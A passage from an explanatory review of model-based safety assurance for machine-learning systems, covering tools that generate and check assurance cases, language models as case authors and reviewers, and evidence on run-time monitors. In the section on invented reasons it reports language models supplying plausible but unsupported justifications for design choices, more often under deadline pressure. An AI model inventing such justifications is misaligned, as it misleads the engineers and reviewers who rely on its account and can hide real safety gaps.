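1 − (rate of dangerous faults that no safety mechanism catches) / (total failure rate of the safety-related parts)

and requires a result above 0.9. The published figures, in failures per billion hours, give 1 − 8.5/129 = 0.934. An error-correcting mechanism catches 99% of the processor's memory faults. If engineers replaced it with one that catches 94%, the result would fall to 0.895 and ACME would mark the evidence.

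A rule can also pass when it should not. Another rule checks that the software switches to a slower mode when an obstacle is closer than a set distance. It checks for the name of this distance but not its value, so it would still pass if somebody set the distance to zero. Wei and colleagues say it checks transitions t4, t5 and t6, but the printed code retrieves t4, t6 and t7.

### When a retrained network invalidates its test report

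For the hospital shuttle, the rule attached to the network's test report might be

`report.network = shuttle.network and report.images >= 3000 and report.missed = 0`

Suppose the engineers retrain the network on winter images:

1. They enter the new network version in the system model. The test report still refers to the old version.
2. They run the evaluation. ACME does not yet react to changes by itself, so the argument looks intact until someone does this.
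3. The rule returns false, and ACME marks the solution under Goal 3, "The network reports people in time".
4. The engineers follow the argument upwards. Goal 3 supports Goal 2, which supports Goal 1, so both have lost part of their support.
5. They test the new network. If it misses two people, the rule still fails, although the report is now current. If it misses nobody, the mark disappears.

Goal 5, on braking when images are too dark or blurred, stays unmarked throughout because the monitor's code has not changed. But the engineers chose the monitor's limits for the old network, and the new network may fail at a brightness the old one could handle. ACME would flag this only if someone had written a rule tying the limits to the network version.

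ACME can also run rules during operation, every 50 milliseconds in the published example. Wei and colleagues tried this with simulated data. One rule checks that the vehicle's obstacle readings are plausible, for instance that depth is between 0 and 10 metres. This rule would not detect a sensor stuck at a plausible value.

### The trial of ACCESS

Three engineers with similar experience each used different tools to develop the same two subsystems, a power supply for the underwater vehicle and a navigation unit for a search-and-rescue robot.

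| Tools | Power supply (minutes) | Navigation unit (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Text documents | 505 | 1,143 |
| Models, without ACME | 262 | 502 |
| Models, with ACME | 87 | 105 |

The engineer using text documents could not do the last two steps, which concern evaluation during operation. Excluding these steps, the times for the power supply were 505, 185 and 83 minutes.

The differences are large, but only one engineer used each set of tools, so some of the gap may be due to the engineers themselves. Wei and colleagues also did not compare the quality of the finished cases. Verifying the engineering files and evaluating the whole case together took the engineer with ACME four minutes and the engineer with documents 380 minutes. Four minutes is enough to run rules, but hardly enough to judge whether the evidence is convincing.

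The paper mentions no neural network in either subsystem, so it doesn't show how the method would handle frequent retraining or large sets of images. ACME evaluated 5,689 model elements in about four seconds and 5.7 million in 48 seconds, but ran out of memory at 569 million. The Vanderbilt toolchain avoids this problem by keeping large data files outside the model.

### Filling in a pattern

ACME checks an existing argument, whereas other tools generate the argument from a pattern with gaps. *Safety Case Generation by Model-based Engineering* (Yan, Foster and Habli, 2021) describes the usual process, in which engineers design the pattern, collect the data in a table, and map each gap to a column. A model transformation then fills the gaps.

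For the shuttle, the repeated part of a pattern might be "{Component} controls the hazard '{hazard}'. *Solution:* {evidence}". The table might contain:

| Hazard | Component | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Person standing in the path | Network and brakes | Image tests, braking calculation |
| Image too dark or blurred | Monitor | Log of monitor tests |
| Shuttle leaves the paved path | Steering | None yet |

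The transformation creates one goal for each row:

- Goal 1: The shuttle is acceptably safe for people on the hospital grounds.
  - Strategy: Argue over each hazard in the table.
    - Goal 2: The network and brakes control the hazard "person standing in the path". *Solution:* image tests, braking calculation.
    - Goal 3: The monitor controls the hazard "image too dark or blurred". *Solution:* log of monitor tests.
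    - Goal 4: The steering controls the hazard "shuttle leaves the paved path". *Undeveloped.*

The empty cell becomes a visible gap in the argument. A hazard missing from the table leaves no gap at all.

Yan and colleagues compare several ways of connecting the data to the pattern. If engineers map individual entries by hand, they have to update the mapping whenever the data change. Linking the pattern to the metamodel instead ("every hazard becomes a goal") lets the program regenerate the argument after each change. Resolute, the tool from the taxiing project, queries the system model directly but works only with AADL. The automatic methods mostly produce the lower part of an argument, which covers the design. The upper part depends on hazard analyses, which engineers often keep in unstructured documents.

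### Hazard analysis as the source of the argument

In *A system-theoretic assurance framework for safety-driven systems engineering* (2024), Ahlbrecht, Sprockhoff and Durak of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) also bring the hazard analysis into the model, combining it with a SysML design and a GSN argument in one modelling tool.

The analysis uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for dangerous interactions as well as broken parts. Analysts first list the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what feedback they receive. For each command, they ask when giving it, or failing to give it, would be dangerous. Finally, they look for scenarios that could lead to these dangerous cases and for ways to prevent them. STPA suits neural networks because it can find hazards even when no part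 malfunctions. ISO 21448 includes it in an appendix.

DLR's example is a simplified collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot. The program turns each level of the analysis into a level of the argument:

| STPA element | Example | Goal in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Loss of the aircraft | No unacceptable risk of this loss |
| Hazard | Aircraft come too close together | The engineers have mitigated the hazard |
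| Control action | Advisory to the pilot | The advisory does not cause the hazard |
| Unsafe control action | No advisory on a collision course | This does not happen in operation |
| Loss scenario | The pilot has selected the wrong mode | The engineers have prevented the scenario |
| Mitigation | The system shows the pilot its current mode | The engineers have built and verified it |

The program also adds the assumptions behind each level, such as "the analysts have found all unsafe control actions". GSN normally leaves assumptions unsupported, but the DLR framework requires a justification for each, for example a peer review. The tool reports an error if the review has not taken place. In the demonstration, the engineers had accepted planned justifications for 12 assumptions but had carried out only 8 of them.

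The main weakness of generated arguments is that if the analysts overlook an unsafe command, the argument omits it too and still looks complete. The tool helps by reminding analysts to look again, but it cannot detect whether they reviewed the analysis carefully or just ticked the box. Ahlbrecht and colleagues warn that generating an argument does not make it correct and that automation may create false confidence. Their demonstration was deliberately unfinished, and the article does not mention a neural network in the system.

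### Well-formed arguments that do not hold

An argument can follow every rule of GSN and still be invalid. Suppose the shuttle's engineers claim that the network reports people in time all year. They support this with one goal for April to September and another for November to March, each with test results. The argument has no loops and every branch ends in evidence, but the claim doesn't follow because neither goal covers October.

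The step from the two goals to the main claim is valid only under a condition. If a property P holds for every case in A and every case in B, it holds for every case in S provided that

S ⊆ A ∪ B,

meaning that each case in S belongs to A or B. Here, S is the whole year, and October belongs to neither part.

*The ForeMoSt approach to building valid model-based safety arguments* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues) notes that such steps are often informal and hard to evaluate rigorously. Earlier researchers had written templates for steps and proved each one valid, but developers can still make mistakes when they fill them in. Viger, Murphy and colleagues therefore generate arguments that Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify after the developers have filled them in (*A Lean Approach to Building Valid Model-Based Safety Arguments*, 2021). In the shuttle example, Lean would reject the step because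 nobody could prove the condition. *Provably Deductive Assurance Cases* (Murphy, 2021) describes how the group connected Lean to its tool for managing models.

Even if Lean accepts every step, the conclusion is only as certain as its premises. Lean can confirm that two seasonal claims cover the year, but the claim about each season still depends on a sample of test images.

### Language models as authors

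A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, like the one behind ChatGPT, not an engineering model. In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, researchers expressed argument patterns as logical rules and had GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo fill them in. The language models could follow the patterns but did not match human experts, so they recommended a semi-automatic process.

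Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, compared assurance cases written by GPT-4o with human-written ones for the same products. They conclude that GPT-4o reproduces the content better than the structure. In two collections, it recovered 99% and 75% of the elements in the human-written cases, but its links between elements matched the human ones much less closely, scoring 0.18 and 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1.

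The figures for content are doubtful. As published, the formula pairs human-written elements with generated ones and counts every pair, however different their texts are. In the second collection, the human-written cases average 24 elements and the generated ones 17, so pairing them at random would "recover" about 71%. The scores for links are uncertain too, partly because the original data contained only the text of the generated elements, and Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o add the links afterwards.

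In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, published in August 2026, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues gave a language model a legal requirement, a short product description and tools for searching a company's own files. The model searched repeatedly, refining its queries, and then wrote a tree of claims, arguments and evidence. The product is a wildfire monitor that uses machine learning to detect smoke and fire in camera images. The 70 generated cases cover cybersecurity under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, but not how often the device misses a fire.

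Of the 356 pieces of evidence in these cases, 307 (86%) cited a source. The other 49 may reveal gaps in the company's documentation. Ikhwantri and colleagues stress that this figure measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct.

They also trained BERT, a smaller language model, to judge whether one statement supports another. It was right for 21 of 24 pairs (88%) taken from an independent auditor's records, but with so few pairs, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 68% and 97%. In a separate study, the product's owner, who is also one of the paper's authors, considered only 42% of this checker's judgements technically correct, while another language model, acting as a judge, agreed with 25%. For a second version of the checker, the figures were 50% and 11%, so the judge was a poor substitute for the owner.

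### Language models as reviewers

Reviewers look for "defeaters", objections that undermine a claim or its evidence. The July photographs are a defeater for the shuttle's test result. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) reported that language models found both known and new defeaters for two systems. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) proposes grading such defeaters automatically with a version of BERT trained on expert judgements.

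Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had four language models write complete reviews of four published assurance cases, including those for an infusion pump and part of Baidu's Apollo driving system. The models applied the GSN standard's criteria, which cover how understandable, well-formed, clearly expressed and convincing an argument is. With three kinds of instructions and five repetitions, they produced 960 reviews. One of the researchers rated each review for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The table gives the average ratings.

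| Language model | Basic instructions | Step-by-step instructions | Steps and a worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

Detailed instructions helped all four language models, but DeepSeek-R1's reviews still scored only about 3 for usefulness on three of the four criteria. The models also graded the assurance cases themselves, and their agreement was close to chance (between −0.16 and 0.15, where 1 is complete agreement).

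The infusion pump's assurance case shows typical successes and errors. DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged the goal "Overinfusion is mitigated" as having no evidence. Gemini wrongly flagged the underinfusion goal, which did have evidence, apparently because both goals were labelled G3. GPT-4.1 found all the duplicate labels in one review, but every language model missed some in other reviews. The models also referred to elements that did not exist and criticised external documents they had never received. A simple query can find duplicate labels and unsupported goals with certainty, so language models are more useful for objections that require an understanding of the content.

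These ratings do not show how many flaws the language models missed, or how accurate they were, because Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of flaws in the four cases. Researchers could create such a list by planting flaws, such as a year-round claim supported only by July photographs, and then count how many the language models and human reviewers find. All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

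### Savings and invented reasons

The main reasons to automate are cost and upkeep. Yu and colleagues cite an air traffic control safety case that may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Few companies can reread that much every time they retrain a model, and small ones may have no compliance staff. A language model that drafts the changes, or lists ten objections of which three are good, could save them considerable time.

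The danger is that a language model will supply a plausible reason for a design choice when the engineers recorded none. Gower, Henshaw and Ji (2026), in *Models as Governed Interfaces for AI-Native MBSE*, tested this with a public SysML v2 model of the Apollo 11 mission. They asked three commercial language models questions such as why the rocket's first stage has five engines. The engineering model does not contain the reason, and its numbers conflict, because five engines of 6.77 meganewtons each produce 33.85 meganewtons, less than the required 34.5. When the questions included deadline pressure, nine of fifteen answers contained claims that the engineering model could not support, all of them historically plausible.

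A plausible but false answer from a language model could hide a real gap in a safety case. The engineers of the runway-sign reader chose their overlap threshold of 0.32 to keep the system available. A language model asked to justify that number might write that they derived it from a hazard rate, which is the justification a reviewer would hope to read.

Gower and colleagues reduced the problem by adding notes on where each value came from and how certain it was, and instructing the language models to rely on them. Only one of 45 answers then contained an unsupported claim. Under deadline pressure, the notes only halved the number of failures.

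Another risk arises when one system both writes and judges the argument. The BERT checker in the wildfire study was trained on cases written by a language model, with every link in them treated as correct. If that model often cites weak evidence, the checker learns to accept it. Gower and colleagues propose quarantining every machine-written entry until a reviewer that did not write it approves it, but they have not tested this rule. A different reviewer may still make the same mistakes, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did, and two language models may have learned from much the same texts. Gower and colleagues want a person to make the final decision on any safety claim, but they acknowledge that their rule cannot prevent that person from approving entries without reading them.

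## Evidence that modelling and the resulting safety measures help

Tools that generate and check assurance cases are useful only if structured models help people do this work. Whether monitors and second channels prevent accidents is a separate question, since a team could keep perfect records of a monitor that never detects anything important, or build an excellent one from handwritten notes. Single-system projects rarely settle either question because most have no comparison group.

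### Inspecting part of a design

Inspectors checking whether a design meets a safety requirement may have to search a large model for the few relevant parts. *Model-based design inspection based on traceability information models and design slicing* (Nejati, 2015) describes certification projects for maritime and energy systems in which meetings about design documents took place over 6 to 18 months. The most pressing problems concerned the link between safety requirements and software design.

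The research group's remedy is the design slice, the part of a SysML model relevant to one requirement. Engineers link each safety requirement to the design elements that fulfil it, and a program follows the links and leaves out everything else. For the hospital shuttle's requirement to stop before it reaches a person, the slice would include the camera, the network, the brake controller and the brakes, but not the doors or the battery charger. The group proved that if a requirement holds in the slice, it also holds in the whole design.

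In a case study with 30 safety requirements, the modelling took about 40 working hours and produced 65 links. Slicing removed 70% of the operations in the structural diagrams and half of the steps in the activity diagrams.

*Traceability and SysML design slices to support safety inspections* (Briand, Falessi and colleagues, 2014) tested the slices in a controlled experiment with two groups of master's students. Both groups inspected a design with planted faults in its structure and behaviour, but only one group also received the relevant slices. The students with slices made more correct decisions, were unsure less often and needed significantly less effort.

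This is fairly strong evidence, because the researchers knew the right answers in advance. But both groups had a SysML model, so the experiment shows the value of links and slices, not the value of models over text. The planted faults were also in the design, not in the links. If an engineer forgot to link the brake controller to its requirement, the slice could omit the faulty part, and inspectors might feel just as certain. A slice would show a deep-learning component as a block with inputs and outputs, so an inspector could see that the output goes to the wrong place, but not that the network fails to detect people in dark coats.

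### Reading a standard as a diagram

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Understanding of Safety Compliance Needs with Models* (de la Vara, Marín and colleagues, 2017) tested whether diagrams help people understand what a safety standard requires. Sixteen computer science students answered questions about parts of DO-178C and the railway standard EN 50128. Each student used a two-page text from one standard and diagrams of the other. A complete set of answers contained 11 items, such as required documents and activities.

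The researchers measured effectiveness by combining precision P, the share of a student's answers that were correct, with recall R, the share of correct items the student found:

F = 2PR / (P + R).

If there are 11 correct items and a student lists 10 items, 8 of them correct, the student's precision is 8/10 and recall is 8/11, which gives F = 0.76. Efficiency is F divided by the time taken. The group later ran a larger experiment with a different kind of diagram, described in *An empirical evaluation of the use of models to improve the understanding* (de la Vara, Marín and colleagues, 2020).

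| | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 16 | 20 |
| Type of diagram | General object diagrams (UML) | Diagrams made for describing processes |
| Effectiveness with diagrams | 17% higher | 22% higher |
| Efficiency with diagrams | 15% higher | 38% higher |
| Statistically significant | No | Yes |

The 2017 result does not rule out a real benefit, because an experiment with 16 people who each do both tasks can reliably detect only a large effect, about three quarters of a standard deviation. The students took almost as long with the diagrams as with the text, so nearly all of the gain came from better answers.

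In an earlier pilot, efficiency was 24% lower with diagrams, possibly because of flaws in the experiment's design. The results improved as the researchers revised their material, which may be because the diagrams got better or because the material came to suit them. An independent group would have to repeat the experiment to find out which.

The students' opinions were mixed. In 2017, seven of the 16 disagreed that the diagrams were easy to understand, and in 2020 the average answer was "undecided". Text seemed to work better than diagrams for showing when a rule applies, so de la Vara and colleagues suggest combining diagrams with tables.

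None of the students in 2017 knew the standards beforehand. The 2020 paper warns that experienced practitioners might give different results. An assessor who has worked with DO-178C for years would probably gain less from a diagram of it.

### What practitioners think of GSN

These experiments did not involve GSN or a neural network, and de la Vara and colleagues noted in 2017 that experiments on safety certification were scarce. Interviews give some idea of how practitioners see structured arguments. Of the 19 people interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 17 had used a structured notation such as GSN, and 11 of these had also written ordinary reports. Many said that the notation helped them and their colleagues organise information. Four had negative views of it, and one of them complained that details of syntax and meaning distracted from the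 essential parts of an argument.

Such opinions matter for adoption, since engineers will avoid a notation they find tiresome. But the opinions don't show whether people find more flaws using GSN than reading a report. A diagram may feel clearer because it leaves out a difficulty that a writer would have to explain in a paragraph.

### What the literature reviews found

Rädler and colleagues reviewed 18 publications on modelling languages for AI and found only one approach that included GSN and a safety analysis, the ALC Toolchain from Vanderbilt. Fourteen of the 18 could describe how to train a network or another learning algorithm, but only six covered the measures for evaluating it. Three presented concepts without evaluating them. Few mentioned user studies, which Rädler and colleagues consider necessary for assessing the benefits.

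Rädler and colleagues found only one safety-related approach partly because they excluded languages that have no AI concepts of their own. This rule would probably exclude the AADL model of the taxiing aircraft, which describes the network as one component among others. The review therefore shows that specialised languages for machine learning mostly do not cover safety arguments, but it provides little evidence of how often safety engineers model systems that contain networks. Its last search was also in February 2024, before several of the more recent safety projects.

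A parallel review, which Rädler and colleagues discuss, used broader criteria and kept 46 studies. Their evaluations were limited:

- Five took place at least partly in industry.
- Four included a user study, one of them with four volunteers.
- Eight studies had no evaluation at all.

About half of the 46 studies evaluated either the modelling or the machine learning, but not both. This is a serious gap, because a study can report that a generated network classifies 95% of images correctly without showing that the modelling language contributed anything. A programmer might have trained the same network quickly without it. To show that the language helped, researchers would have to measure something it is supposed to change, such as working hours or mistakes. Only two of the studies dealt with monitoring during operation, and one of these is evidently MoDALAS, the rover framework.

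### When an alarm counts as correct

The evidence on run-time monitors depends heavily on what researchers count as a success. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) reviews monitors for networks that interpret sensor data, and notes that much of the research tests whether a monitor recognises data unlike the training data. But a network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and misread a familiar one. The review therefore recommends scoring monitors on how well they detect wrong outputs.

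An invented example shows how much this changes the result. Suppose the shuttle's network is wrong on 5% of familiar images and 40% of unfamiliar ones. Its monitor flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar one, so it scores perfectly on the usual test. Of 1,000 images, 100 are unfamiliar in summer and 500 in winter.

| | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images flagged | 100% | 100% |
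| Familiar images flagged | 0% | 0% |
| Network errors caught | 40 of 85 (47%) | 200 of 225 (89%) |
| Correct outputs rejected | 60 of 915 (7%) | 300 of 775 (39%) |

In summer, this perfect detector of unfamiliar images misses more than half of the network's errors. In winter it catches most of them, but it also rejects so many correct outputs that the shuttle would hardly move. Only the mix of images differs between the seasons, since the network and the monitor stay the same. A manufacturer therefore can't apply a monitor's published detection rate to a new place without knowing how often unfamiliar scenes occur there.

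A monitor that rejected 10% of images at random would catch about 10% of errors. The summer monitor rejects the same share and catches 47%, almost five times as many. In winter it rejects half of the images and catches 89%, less than twice as many as random rejection would.

The road worker SMIRK rejected is a real example of the problem. Such alarms might count as successes in a test for unfamiliar clothing, but they are failures in a brake that is supposed to stop for pedestrians.

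### Different causes of error

A single overall detection rate can also hide differences between kinds of error. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish several threats during operation and recommend testing a monitor on each one judged likely in the safety analysis. The table applies their categories to the shuttle.

| Threat | Example | Consequence for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Error on familiar data | The network misses a person in an ordinary scene | A check for unfamiliar images gives no warning |
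| Novelty | An animal crosses the path, but the network has learned no such category | The network cannot give a correct answer, so the fallback must work without one |
| Changed image quality | Fog, dusk or a faulty camera | Noise reduction or a backup sensor may help |
| Changed content | A network trained in summer meets people in winter clothes | The image is sharp, so noise reduction does not help |
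| Deliberate attack | Someone paints misleading lines on the path | The attack may fool an ordinary monitor too |

For changed content, Ferreira and colleagues also rule out backup sensors. This seems too strict for the shuttle, because a laser scanner would detect an obstacle whatever the person was wearing, and stopping for every obstacle may be acceptable at 10 km/h on a footpath. Their objection makes more sense for a car. They explain elsewhere in the survey that a simple laser cannot distinguish a pedestrian from another vehicle, and that a car that stopped for every object it detected would be of little use.

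The survey also corrects an imbalance in earlier surveys, which concentrated on detection methods. Besides detection, a monitor needs a safe reaction and a requirement derived from a hazard. If the shuttle's monitor recognises a missed person one second before impact at full speed, the shuttle is 2.8 metres away but needs 3.3 metres to stop. This detection would still count as a success in a benchmark of stored images.

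### From detection rates to fewer accidents

The detection rates published for individual systems cannot simply be averaged, because researchers count different things. SMIRK's figures are per image, for example, while the rover's test results concern simulated weather conditions. The most informative comparison is between what happens to the vehicle with the monitor and without it. The underwater vehicle is one of the few cases with such a comparison. It left far fewer missions unfinished with the thruster software than without it, but that result combines the effects of the monitor, the network and the thruster adjustments.

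Machine learning is more commonly monitored outside vehicles, but usually for a different purpose. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 sources, including 36 from outside the research literature, such as company blogs and white papers. Much of this monitoring is meant to detect a gradual decline in performance so that engineers can repair or retrain the system. Because the correct answers are often unknown during operation, monitors track changes in the input data or the network's outputs instead.

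Monitoring the incoming data for changes has the same weakness as checking for unfamiliar images. The data may change without harming the network's performance, or the network may fail on data that look the same as before. Monitoring also works over a longer time scale. An alert that the average image has darkened over a month could prompt a hospital to retest its shuttle, but it could not stop the shuttle when a person is in its path.

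Naveed and colleagues found that monitoring of technical properties, such as performance and changes in data, receives far more attention than monitoring of responsible use, and has more mature tools. They also cite an earlier review of AI in healthcare that found little evidence or practical guidance on monitoring performance. Makers of medical devices therefore have little to rely on when they choose a monitor, even though they must keep watching for risks after a device goes on sale.

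### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

Critics of assurance cases object that the method invites confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as support for what one already believes. People who write a safety case set out to show that a product is safe, so they may look for evidence that fits the claim and stop when every branch of the argument has some. A neat diagram can then make the argument look stronger than it is.

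The best-known example is the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, and they missed the danger that destroyed it. This accident shows that the bias can be fatal, but not how common it is. It also doesn't show whether a different method would have prevented the mistake, since inspectors with a checklist could have made the same assumption.

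Safety work on neural networks contains smaller examples, such as the looser test limit in SMIRK's safety case and the mismatched distances in the runway-sign reader's requirements. Confirmation bias could explain these mistakes, but ordinary oversight would explain them equally well.

Defenders of assurance cases accept part of the criticism. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for a stricter method, calls confirmation bias "a natural concern" because the people writing a case are trying to support the system. It says competent outside reviewers are a good defence but notes that they usually take part only occasionally, and mostly near the end. By then the design may be expensive to change.

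The proposal therefore requires every case to include a search for defeaters, or objections, much as safety engineering requires a hazard log. It also introduces the countercase, an argument for the opposite of the main claim. The shuttle's engineers would have to write the strongest argument they can that the shuttle is *not* acceptably safe. They might start with the missing winter photographs, then ask what happens when a person in a dark coat steps onto the path at dusk. This is meant to find flaws and also to make cases shorter, because engineers who know which doubts matter don't need to add extra evidence as a precaution.

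*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of objection. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a log entry showing that the shuttle failed to stop for a nurse. An undercutting defeater removes a reason for believing the claim without showing that it is false, such as the discovery that test images were also in the training data. The templates list personal bias as a possible defeater of the whole case. The paper also proposes calculating how much doubt the objections leave, but calls this "very much a research topic" and expects engineers to rely on judgement in many situations.

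This reply is reasonable, but the same problem can arise in choosing the objections. Engineers who want a product approved can list ten objections that are easy to answer. A tool can check that each has an answer, and the argument will then look even more thorough. The method probably works best if the people who write the objections gain nothing from the product's approval.

In Briand's experiment, the slices made inspectors more certain as well as more often correct. Critics worry that structure will also increase certainty when the evidence is poor. The experiment could not test this because the faults were all in the design they inspected.

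### The missing comparison

None of these studies had independent assessors judge the results of different teams assuring the same product, some with models and others with documents. The trial of ACCESS came closest, but it compared working times, not the quality of the finished cases.

The hospital shuttle would suit such an experiment. Every team would receive the same network, data and number of working hours, and the organisers would hide ten faults in the material. For example, a test report might belong to an older network, or two documents might state different speed limits. Halfway through, the organisers would replace the network with a retrained version, since models should help most when something changes. Assessors would receive all the cases in the same format, so they could not tell which teams had used models.

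This would take many teams. Suppose that teams with documents find 60% of the faults and teams with models find 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers need about

7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.2² ≈ 78

opportunities to find a fault in each group, or eight teams with ten faults each. But a careful team will find most of its faults and a careless one few, so the ten results from one team are not independent. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 between them raises the number to 15 teams per group, 30 in all. An experiment of this size would be practical only with a much smaller task than SMIRK.

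A cheaper version would test only the assessors. Researchers would prepare one safety case as a linked model and as a text, plant the same faults in both, and give each assessor one version. A query could find some of the faults, such as an outdated test report. Others would require judgement, such as test images that all come from one sunny week. For each fault, the researchers would record whether the assessor found it and how confident the assessor was in the claim it affects. If assessors with the model found more of the outdated reports but were also more confident in the claims based on the sunny week, the result would support both the view that modelling helps assessors find faults and the criticism that it makes them overconfident.
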